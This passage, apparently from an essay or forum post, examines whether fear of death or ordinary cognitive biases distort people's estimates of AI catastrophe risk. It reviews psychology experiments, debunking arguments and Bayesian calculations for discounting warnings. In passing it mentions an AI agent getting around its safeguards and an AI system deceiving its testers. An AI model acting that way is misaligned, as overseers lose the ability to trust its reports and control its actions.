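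Researchers can also profit from dismissing the danger, since alarm could lead to regulation or make it harder to sell AI products. If this affects their judgement, those who work for companies should be less worried than academics. The UCL survey's results are mixed. Researchers at companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none of them named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with 2% of those at universities and research organisations. But they were just as likely as academics to name existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer was at least 5% among researchers in both industry and academia.

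Commercial interest may therefore affect how researchers see public criticism more than how they see extinction. Company researchers may also dismiss public fears because they know more about the technology. The surveys provide little information about executives and founders, who are a tiny part of the profession but have the most money at stake.

Alarm isn't in itself a sign of bias. Staff at AI companies now also react to incidents they have seen. An engineer who watches an AI agent get around its safeguards has new evidence of danger and good reason to worry more. If such evidence explains their worry, staff who know the details of an incident should be more concerned than similar colleagues who don't, and should become less concerned if the company fixes the problem and the fix survives further testing. Someone whose alarm came from a fear of dying would have less reason to be reassured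 by the fix.

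## Which other explanations of biased judgement have better support?

People may fear AI for reasons other than death. AI could make a career impossible to plan, do things that people thought only humans could do, and take over decisions that people used to make for themselves. Some psychologists think that uncertainty, loss of meaning or loss of control makes people defend their beliefs, and that reminders of death do so only because they cause one of these. Other biases come from the shortcuts people use to judge any risk they know little about, and don't require a threat.

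### Uncertainty

In *An enquiry concerning the principles of cultural norms and values*, van den Bos, Poortvliet and colleagues (2005) compared uncertainty with death by changing one word in the usual writing task. Some students at Utrecht University wrote about the thought of their death, and others about "the thought of your being uncertain". The researchers argued that people need to feel sure of the world and their place in it, and that fair treatment and shared values help them cope when they feel unsure.

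In one experiment, 100 students imagined applying to a company that graded either all nine parts of its selection process or only one. In another, 126 students did a task, and only some had a say in how the experimenter would divide lottery tickets. The table shows how much angrier the less fair treatment made students, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Students wrote about | Job application | Lottery tickets |
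|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Their own death | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Watching television | not tested | 0.2 |

Unfair treatment affected students' reactions about twice as much after they wrote about uncertainty as after they wrote about death. Among those who wrote about death, 24% in the job experiment and 36% in the lottery experiment mentioned uncertainty, while none of the students who wrote about uncertainty mentioned death. In the lottery experiment, the students who wrote about death reacted significantly to unfair treatment only if they had mentioned uncertainty. Perhaps reminders of death affect people by making them think about uncertainty, although the students who mentioned it unprompted may already have been more anxious.

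These experiments had only 21 to 25 people per condition. The difference between the uncertainty and death conditions was barely significant in the job experiment (*p* = 0.04) and appears not to have been significant in the lottery experiment (*p* of about 0.1, estimated from the published averages). Both tasks also concerned fairness, which favoured the uncertainty theory, as the researchers recognised.

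In their next experiment, which was closer to a test of worldview defence, 84 Utrecht students read an article in which a student from a rival university praised or insulted their own university. The insults increased anger by 1.5 points among students who had written about death and by 0.9 among those who had written about uncertainty, a difference that could easily be chance. They increased sadness less in the death group (0.2 points) than in the uncertainty group (1.1).

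Later research on religion is consistent with the fairness experiments. Van den Bos, van Ameijde and van Gorp (2006) reported in *On the Psychology of Religion* that thinking about personal uncertainty made people react more negatively to strongly antireligious statements. Their evidence came from an online study of 1,529 people and a laboratory experiment with 151. Both studies were done before preregistration was common, so they need the same caution as the mortality salience studies of that time.

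People who dislike being unsure about AI could decide either that catastrophe is certain or that the idea is nonsense. This dislike would then push risk estimates toward both extremes. One forum writer who is sceptical of AI risk suggested that people dislike the unknown and so distrust every new technology, from nuclear power to genetic engineering. In that case, the dislike would mostly raise estimates.

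### Loss of meaning

Heine, Proulx and Vohs (2006) argue in *The Meaning Maintenance Model* that people rely on a network of expected connections between things and are disturbed when something breaks the pattern. In a 1949 experiment that inspired the model, psychologists showed people some playing cards in the wrong colours, such as a black queen of hearts. About one person in ten could not work out what was wrong, and some of them became quite distressed. Heine and colleagues think people respond to such a disruption by reaffirming some other belief, even an unrelated one. They regard death as one of many such disruptions.

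Proulx and Heine tested this in *The Case of the Transmogrifying Experimenter*, using a disruption unrelated to death. While students filled in a questionnaire, the experimenter went to a filing cabinet and stepped back, and an identically dressed woman took her place. Only about 10% of students noticed. The students then set a bond for a woman arrested for prostitution, as in the 1989 experiments with judges and students. Among the 81 participants, those exposed to the switch and those who had written about death set similar bonds. Taken together, these two groups set higher bonds than the control group (*d* = 0.70).

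A second experiment, with 46 students, found the same effect of the switch and no increase in death-related words. Proulx and Heine took this as a sign that thoughts of death played no part in the effect. But with so few students, the groups had to differ by about 0.6 words for the result to be statistically significant. When Rife and colleagues had thousands of students write about their own deaths, the difference between groups was only 0.17 words.

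In a third experiment, 52 students drank iced tea containing food colouring, believing the drink was a herbal memory aid. Those who expected it to make them anxious set lower bonds after the switch than those who expected no side effects. Presumably they blamed the drink for their unease and had less need to reaffirm their morals. The result fits the theory, but the *p*-value was again just under 0.05, and the experiment had no group that saw the same experimenter throughout.

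In related experiments, an absurd parable by Kafka made people affirm other sources of meaning, and absurdist art increased their reported need for structure, as did reminders of death. No direct replication of the switched-experimenter study seems to have appeared. Its measure also failed to show an effect in two larger studies by Treger, Benau and Timko, where death reminders did not change the bonds participants set.

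This theory's prediction about AI is too broad to be very useful. A machine that writes a moving poem might unsettle someone who thought only humans could do that. But the person could respond by becoming more patriotic or harsher towards criminals, without changing their mind about AI.

### Loss of control

Compensatory control theory holds that people who feel they lack control over their lives look for it elsewhere, such as in God or the government. In a 2008 experiment by Aaron Kay and colleagues, participants recalled events that either weakened or strengthened their sense of control. Those with a weakened sense of control believed more strongly in a God who controls events, but no more strongly in a God who created the world. This helps distinguish a need for control from fear of death, because God could offer an afterlife in either role.

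The original experiment had nine people per group. Seven later studies measured the same effect alongside other questions, and the combined estimate was 0.60 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.96. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, then repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States (*Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, 2018). They found moderate to strong evidence of no effect in either country. Americans who generally felt less in control did believe more in a controlling God, but this correlation could have many causes, and it did not appear among the Dutch.

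The theory also predicts that powerlessness makes people see patterns that aren't there. Whitson and Galinsky, in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (2008), reported six experiments in which people who lacked control were more likely to see such patterns, such as images in visual noise or conspiracies. Van Elk and Lodder, in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018), ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy theories and similar beliefs, and found no effect. They also reanalysed a review of 55 control-threat studies and found strong evidence of publication bias. Correcting for it reduced the average effect to an *r* of 0.19, or a *d* of about 0.38, which is almost the same as the 0.37 that Chen and colleagues recommended assuming for mortality salience.

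The most recent evidence comes from five studies in *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat* (Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche, 2026). Four tested the prediction that people who feel less in control pay more attention to social norms and therefore remember them more accurately. They found no convincing evidence for it. The fifth tested whether such people instead misremember norms in ways that favour their own group, and also found no convincing evidence. The report was preregistered, and someone outside the team reproduced the analysis. Fritsche was not a hostile critic of the theory behind the prediction, having helped to develop it.

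The five studies tested only one possible effect of losing control, that people become more alert to what their group believes, and did not support it. If the effect were real, frightened newcomers to an AI safety forum might absorb its views more readily.

Even if losing control affects beliefs, we can't assume in which direction. *Control Deprivation Decreases, Not Increases, Belief in a Controlling God* (2019) reports an experiment with 246 people in which losing control weakened belief in a controlling God among those who saw themselves as highly independent. With AI, someone who feels powerless might trust regulators to handle the danger and so estimate a lower risk. Or they might see a hidden plan behind a chatbot's odd answers and estimate a higher one.

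Researchers could use AI catastrophe arguments to separate these theories from fear of death, because some of the arguments involve a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies. One group could read a scenario in which AI keeps everyone healthy but makes all the important decisions, and another group a scenario in which AI kills everyone. If both scenarios made people equally defensive, death would not be a necessary part of the explanation.

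### Biases that need no threat

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) gathered experiments on how people misjudge probabilities and applied them to human extinction. Ten years later, another AI safety researcher drafted a shorter list, for a research agenda, of biases that had survived psychology's replication problems. A prospective co-author objected that AI academics wouldn't know the field, so the list was left out and appeared online only years later.

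That list included the illusion of control, persistence with failing projects, and fondness for whatever one sees often. All three would make developers too confident that their systems are safe. The researcher focused on reasons for underestimating the danger because excessive fear did not seem to be slowing AI development. We therefore can't use the list to judge whether human biases lower estimates of AI risk on balance.

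A large number of experiments doesn't guarantee that a bias is real. The researcher's evidence included a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments on familiarity and a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 on the illusion of control. The 2010 review of mortality salience covered 277 experiments. A bias is easier to trust when its effect is too large for selective publication to explain.

Overconfidence has better support. Yudkowsky describes a study in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 20 of the 1,000 true answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Training helped another group, but 19% of the answers still fell outside their ranges. A review of 34 experiments on how well people judge their own certainty also found strong overconfidence.

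Overconfidence makes estimates too extreme, so it could affect someone who is 99% sure of doom as much as someone who puts the chance at one in a million. Yudkowsky, who later became well known for predicting that AI will cause human extinction, admits he once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025. By 2008 he thought this forecast was "complete gibberish".

### Memorable events and detailed stories

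People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, participants thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with the papers' selective coverage. These correlations are very strong, but newspapers may also print what readers already find alarming.

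Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody can remember one. They may also treat the worst disaster they have experienced as the worst that can happen, as people living on flood plains often do. But many people have seen a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and remembering it could make an AI catastrophe seem more likely than the evidence warrants.

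Vivid details can also make a story more convincing, even though each one makes it less probable. In one experiment, business students offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on a flight home from Thailand, but only $7.44 for insurance covering the whole trip, including that flight. In another, 65% of 125 students betting real money on dice chose a sequence that could not come up unless a shorter sequence, also on offer, came up too. Yudkowsky reports that every attempt to explain the mistake as a misunderstanding of the question has failed.

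A detailed account of how AI will destroy humanity may therefore seem too likely. So may a detailed explanation of why engineers, regulators and market forces will prevent it. People also tend to overestimate the chance that a whole series of things will happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will. Suppose a catastrophe requires seven steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it. Its probability is

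$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

which is lower than most people would guess. But if there are seven independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$$

which is higher than most people would guess. The same weakness in judging combined probabilities would make people too worried by the first argument and not worried enough by the second.

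### Liking the technology

People often judge a technology's risks by how they feel about it overall. In a 2000 study, telling people that a technology such as nuclear power had greater benefits made them think it was less risky, even though they were told nothing about its risks. Telling them that it was riskier made them think it was less beneficial. The pattern became much stronger when people had to answer quickly.

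A general feeling about AI could explain why enthusiasts discount the danger, even if they have no longing to escape death. Someone excited about AI's benefits would rate its risks lower whether they hoped for a cure for ageing or just a better search engine. Someone who hates AI-generated art might rate extinction as more likely for equally poor reasons. In Ermut's survey, positive attitudes to AI correlated at −0.68 with anxiety about it. This is what one would expect if a general feeling shaped both answers, but it could also happen if people had weighed the evidence.

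Knowledge seems to reduce this bias. In another study, financial analysts judged unfamiliar stocks with higher returns to be safer, but judged familiar stocks with higher returns to be riskier, in line with economic theory. Yudkowsky recalls having no anxiety about AI while he expected huge benefits from it, and becoming worried only after studying the subject in detail.

### Neglect of scale

In one study, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The usual explanation is that they pictured one exhausted bird and chose an amount based on how it made them feel. In a study of drinking water, however, people would pay more to remove a larger risk of death, though only four times as much for a risk about 600 times as large.

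This bias affects how much people care about an outcome, so it need not change how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might treat it as hardly worse than a 5% chance of a disaster that kills a million people. A related mistake could distort the estimate itself. If chances of 1% and 0.0001% both feel small, people may write down 1% when their evidence supports a far lower number.

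### Optimism about oneself

Most people think they are less likely than their peers to get cancer or have a car accident. They are also too optimistic about how long their own work will take. In one study, psychology students took an average of 55 days to finish their theses, seven days longer than they had predicted they would need if everything went as badly as possible. In another, only 45% of students finished an academic project by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting.

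AI developers who make the same mistake will underestimate how long it takes to make their systems safe. They may also underestimate how long it takes to build powerful systems, which would make a catastrophe in the next few years seem more likely than it is. The tendency to think that accidents happen to other people is harder to apply to extinction, because nobody can be safer than their peers if everyone dies. People who are optimistic about their own lives are often pessimistic about their country's future, so it isn't obvious which attitude they bring to a threat that is both personal and collective.

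### From a general bias to a bias about AI

The effect of a bias can depend on a person's job. Woocher (2008), who reviewed the psychology of warnings about violent conflict, concluded that analysts will tend to overestimate the risks while policymakers will tend to resist preventive action. The same could be true of AI safety researchers and the governments they advise, but that would need testing.

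Several of these biases have better support than worldview defence, and they don't depend on a reader being frightened. But a bias that affects bets on dice or guesses about causes of death might be weaker, or absent, when an engineer judges an AI system they have studied for years. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that psychologists had not yet done experiments on existential risk. Researchers have since measured at least one influence on judgements about extinction. People who first saw examples of rare events gave far lower estimates, but we can't tell from that result whether the higher or the lower estimates were closer to the truth.

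Researchers could test the effect of vivid details by asking one group for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and another for the probability that it will do so by designing a virus. The second probability can't be higher than the first. If the second group gave higher answers on average, the details must have distorted somebody's judgement. The researchers still wouldn't know whether the first group's estimate was too low, the second's too high, or both.

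## Does explaining a belief psychologically count against it?

Even if fear of death led some people to believe in AI catastrophe and others to dismiss it, that would not show that either group was wrong. People who explain their opponents' beliefs psychologically often fail to distinguish three claims: that a belief has an emotional cause, that the person isn't justified in holding it, and that it is false.

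An anxious homeowner might become convinced that the boiler is leaking carbon monoxide. At first the belief rests only on anxiety, so it is unjustified, but it may still be true. If the homeowner buys a detector and the alarm goes off, the belief becomes justified, even though it began with anxiety. If the detector later proves faulty, the belief may have been false even though it was justified.

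### Causes and reasons

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that it was the source of his views on alienation. Even if it was, refuting those views still requires finding flaws in the reasons Marx gave for them.

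C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for a common form of this mistake, in which people assume that their opponent is wrong and skip to explaining how the opponent came to be wrong. The name comes from a fictional boy, Ezekiel Bulver. His father argues that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replies that he only says so because he is a man. In a passage that a reader quotes under *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis complains that Bulverists try to show "that the other man has causes and not reasons", while assuming that their own beliefs have reasons and not causes.

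Lewis imagined someone who has done their accounts and thinks they have a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, we have to check the sums. The person's psychology becomes interesting only if the sums are wrong.

That advice works when we can check the sums. If the accounts were lost and we had only the person's word, a habit of wishful thinking would be a good reason to doubt it. Most people are in that position with AI, because they can't assess the technical arguments and have to decide whom to trust. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) starts from our dependence on other people's word and asks when we can reasonably reject it on the grounds that they are biased.

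A cause can also be a reason. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, imagines believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and also supports it. Similarly, "you only think AI is dangerous because you saw it get around its safeguards" is hardly a criticism, whereas "you only think so because you're afraid of dying" is one if it's true.

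### When a debunking argument works

A debunking argument starts from what explains a belief and concludes that the belief is poorly supported. Philosophers have used such arguments about subjects as varied as colour, mathematics and religion, as Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, points out. Kahane breaks them down into two premises and a conclusion:

1. *Causal premise.* A certain process explains why the person holds the belief.
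2. *Epistemic premise.* That process doesn't track the truth.
3. *Conclusion.* The person isn't justified in holding the belief.

The clearest case is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. The coin would land the same way whether the belief was true or false, so a person who learns that their belief came from a coin flip should stop relying on it. Bias can work similarly. Kahane describes a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so even if he did the opposite.

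Fear of death seems to fit the epistemic premise. People feared dying long before AI existed, and they would fear it whether or not AI was dangerous. But fear that comes from watching AI systems misbehave can track the truth. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes finding an argument for catastrophe intellectually convincing in 2022 but doing little about it, because the danger didn't feel real. It began to feel real in 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident may have caused more fear than it warranted, but a fear of dying that was there all along can't explain the timing.

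Establishing the causal premise takes more than showing that fear contributed to a belief. If Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, yet this is no reason to doubt his belief. Kahane therefore requires the distorting process to exclude any influence that tracks the truth. The argument fails if fear merely led someone to evidence that convinced them, or if fear produced the belief but the person now holds it for good reasons they found later. It may still succeed if fear also determined which reasons seemed good.

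Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that the belief is false. If someone's 30% estimate of AI catastrophe rests only on fear, they should abandon it, but they have no reason to replace it with zero. They should go back to the evidence, which might support 3% or 50%.

Kahane was writing about moral beliefs, which people can often defend only by appealing, eventually, to intuition. Debunking is most damaging at that point, because the belief has no other support. Much of the dispute about AI concerns facts that people can investigate, but some of it depends on intuition, such as whether humans could control something far more intelligent than themselves. The possibility that fear has influenced someone's answer is more serious when that answer depends on what feels plausible.

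Philosophers disagree about whether someone who has weighed the evidence correctly should become less confident on learning that fear may have impaired their judgement. Some think they should, since they can't tell for themselves whether they got it right. Others, including White, argue against this. One reason to stay confident is that the evidence hasn't changed. But someone who can't rule out the impairment would be wise at least to have another person check their reasoning.

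### Can any argument separate danger from projected fear?

Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, and later came to think he had been using fear of the end of the world like an addictive drug. His *Consider chilling out in 2028*, published in mid-2025, sets out a version of the projection claim discussed earlier. His father had a similar theory about earlier scares, that people who couldn't face their own mortality turned plausible concerns into existential crises. Valentine has become less sure that mortality explains all of the fear, and suggests distress from early infancy as another possible source.

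In the discussion that followed, Valentine described two worlds. In one, humanity is heading for an AI catastrophe. In the other, frightened people project their terror onto the world and then assure one another that the danger is real. He claimed that hardly any argument for doom, however sound, would let us tell which world we live in.

A psychological explanation can count somewhat against a belief, because people have to evaluate arguments with the same minds that fear may have affected. If fear makes weak arguments feel strong, a frightened person will find the case for doom compelling whether or not doom is likely, and hearing more arguments won't help. Valentine compares worried people to someone having a panic attack in a burning building. Proving that the building is on fire doesn't show that the person is thinking clearly.

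But he goes too far in saying that the soundness of an argument doesn't matter. A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so a sound argument that catastrophe is coming would settle the question. The *feeling* that an argument is sound can't settle it, but people can check the premises, including people who aren't frightened. If a safety researcher reports that an AI system deceived its testers, an engineer who has never worried about AI can read the logs and repeat the test.

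Another participant pointed out that the two worlds aren't really alternatives, because people could be terrified whether or not the world is dangerous. Learning that they are terrified would make some arguments less useful, but it wouldn't rule out the danger. The participant added that many people put the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 5% to 20%. Discounting some of their arguments would lower those figures somewhat, but it wouldn't make the problem negligible.

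To test his idea, Valentine proposed that the community stop and reconsider if the situation in January 2028 still felt much as it did in 2025. He compared the community's mood to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising in pitch. Critics replied that most people with short timelines expected the decisive years to come in the 2030s, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly count against them. One added that a delay is little evidence of how dangerous superintelligent AI will be when it arrives.

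Forecasts offer a better test of the Shepard tone. If fear drives them, forecasters should keep predicting that the end is near, whatever happens. One commenter originally expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045, moved away from that prediction by 2018 because progress seemed slow, and returned to it after seeing the models behind ChatGPT. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, said in mid-2025 that his forecast had shifted about a year later over the previous twelve months. These are only two people, but both made their forecasts less frightening when they thought the evidence called for it.

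### How much should fear discount a warning?

Fear can weaken a warning without making it worthless, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose an expert speaks up about AI with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. The warning's likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly it favours danger over safety, is then

$$\frac{0.6}{0.2} = 3$$

Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise this to 25% after hearing the warning.

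Now suppose fear makes 40% of experts speak up regardless of the evidence, while the other 60% respond as before. The ratio falls to

$$\frac{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.76}{0.52} \approx 1.5$$

and the warning raises the 10% estimate to only 14%. An expert's silence is as informative as it was before, because in this example the frightened experts never stay silent. It halves the odds of danger in both cases.

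The warning would carry no information only if fear made every expert speak up. Valentine's claim therefore requires an overwhelming bias, but the effects researchers have measured after reminders of death are small.

His worry about agreement is stronger. The table shows how the chance of danger, again starting at 10%, changes when five experts all give warnings. The last row assumes a 40% chance of a shared panic that makes all five give warnings together. Apart from the effects of fear, the experts form their views independently.

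| Influence of fear | Likelihood ratio of five warnings | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 96% |
| Affects 40% of experts, each separately | 6.7 | 43% |
| 40% chance of a shared panic | 1.1 | 11% |

Experts' agreement is still good evidence if fear affects each expert independently, but if fear spreads through the whole group, five warnings are weaker evidence than one, because unanimity suggests a panic. Real experts also read the same papers and talk to one another, so even without fear their agreement would be weaker evidence than the first row suggests.

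Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on attitudes that evolution has given everyone. According to Parfit, the evolutionary explanation means that we can't cite universal agreement as evidence for the attitude, but it leaves open whether the attitude is justified. Likewise, a shared fear of death would be a reason to judge views about AI catastrophe by the arguments for them rather than by how many people hold them.

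These discounts don't apply to an argument we can check directly. If an expert publishes the data and code behind a result, other people can test it without knowing why the expert spoke up. Fear might still have influenced which results the expert published, so it is worth looking for any they left out.

### The same discount for reassurance

Someone could turn Valentine's argument around and say that we can't use arguments for safety to tell a safe world from one in which people who can't bear to think about death reassure one another. If his argument were enough to dismiss people who worry about AI, this one would be enough to dismiss those who don't.

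The same calculation applies to reassurance. Suppose a sceptical expert offers reassurance with probability 0.6 if AI is safe and 0.2 if it is dangerous. Hearing it should lower a 10% estimate of danger to 3.6%. If avoidance makes 40% of experts offer reassurance regardless of the evidence, and the rest respond as before, the estimate should fall only to 7.1%.

Suppose we put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and then one expert warns and another reassures. Their statements cancel out, so the estimate stays at 10%. It also stays there if we discount both for bias. But it drops to 5% if we discount only the warning, and rises to 19% if we discount only the reassurance. People can therefore move an estimate a long way in the direction they prefer just by psychoanalysing one side.

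Kahane says that anyone who attributes an opponent's belief to a distorting influence should at least rule out the same influence on their own belief. The philosopher Peter Singer has suggested that common views on abortion and euthanasia may be a product of two thousand years of Christianity. Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have said the same of Singer's utilitarianism.

The bias on one side may be stronger than on the other, and a measured difference would justify discounting the two sides' views unequally. But no one has measured whether the biases differ, and the 40% in these examples is an invented figure.

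### Does behaviour show what people really believe?

Some people who talk about the end of the world may not believe it will happen. In *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024), a post on an Oxford practical ethics blog, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that many people enjoy apocalyptic stories and become absorbed in them as a kind of make-believe. He proposes judging whether a belief is sincere by whether people care about the quality of their evidence and whether they act on what they say.

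Levy cites a poll from May 2012 in which 8% of people worldwide said the apocalypse would come that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few of them seem to have visited loved ones or taken out large loans, which they would not have had to repay if the world ended. Even among the Millerites, a religious movement that expected the world to end in the 1840s, there are only a few reports of people abandoning their businesses, and most are anecdotal.

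Climate scientists who predict catastrophe gather evidence under hostile scrutiny, and they show anxiety about the future or decide not to have children, so Levy concludes that a taste for the apocalypse doesn't explain their views. He suspects that this taste explains some of the public enthusiasm for predicting AI doom, but thinks it is probably too soon to judge AI experts.

The behaviour of people in the AI risk community gives some sign that they are sincere. According to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, they ask whether it is ethical to have children now and say there is no point in saving for retirement. By Levy's standard, if they act on this, they probably mean it. Valentine mentions the same talk as a symptom of a community in distress. Both could be right, since someone whose belief comes entirely from terror will act on it as sincerely as someone who has studied the evidence.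 The behavioural test can therefore rule out make-believe but not projection. It also can't show that a belief is true, since any Millerites who did give up their businesses were sincere and wrong.

Ordinary behaviour is also weak evidence of insincerity. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% has an 80% chance of needing a pension, so they should keep paying into it. One person in the 2025 discussion, who had worked hard since about 2015 on projects meant to help save the world, said he would work about as hard if he expected powerful AI five years sooner or fifteen years later. Behaviour is better evidence of sincerity or insincerity when people say they are nearly certain that the world will end by a particular date.

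Levy's question about evidence is more useful for deciding whether a belief is justified. He applies it to the common argument that we can ignore predictions of catastrophe because earlier ones failed. He thinks our fascination with the apocalypse is a reason for some caution, but that it matters how many experts accepted each prediction. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation convinced relatively few experts, and most scientific papers on climate change in the 1970s predicted warming rather than an ice age.

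### What someone who suspects their own fear can do

Neither calm nor panic shows whether an estimate is right. One forum member worried that not feeling more frightened might mean their belief in AI risk was a form of self-deception. After trying to picture the catastrophe, they felt a calm sadness rather than panic. People can believe the same thing with very different feelings, so it helps to look at how the belief changes with the evidence.

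A diary would help show whether fear is affecting someone's estimate of the risk. Each evening for a month or two, the person could write down their estimate, their mood and anything they had learned about AI that day. If the estimate is usually 10% but jumps to 30% after a bad night with no relevant news, mood is probably affecting it, and the person could rely on the estimates from ordinary days instead. If it changes only after new results or better arguments, there is less reason to suspect fear, though a steady fear could still be keeping every estimate too high or too low.

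They could also ask themselves whether the opposite news would have led them to the same conclusion, which is the question that exposes Kahane's doting mother. Someone who becomes more worried when AI progress speeds up, and also when it slows down because "the companies must be hiding something", should be suspicious of their own reasoning. So should someone who finds every new result reassuring. Writing down beforehand what would raise or lower their estimate makes this pattern easier to notice.

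It also helps to list the main claims behind the estimate and ask someone who doesn't share the fear, such as a sceptic with the right technical knowledge, to check them. Sceptics may have biases too, so it is better to ask two people who disagree with each other. If both accept a claim, it no longer depends on anyone's fear. Where they disagree about a claim that nobody can check, it is more honest to give a wide range of probabilities than a precise figure.

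The distress deserves attention whether or not it has distorted the estimate. Valentine has argued that people gripped by this kind of fear need to face it before they can do anything useful about AI. Other forum members objected that people can do good work while they come to terms with their emotions, and that waiting to be healed can become as paralysing as the fear. Someone who is too frightened to sleep can get help now and reconsider the probability later. Until the estimate has settled, it would be sensible to put off decisions that are hard to reverse, such as cashing in a pension.
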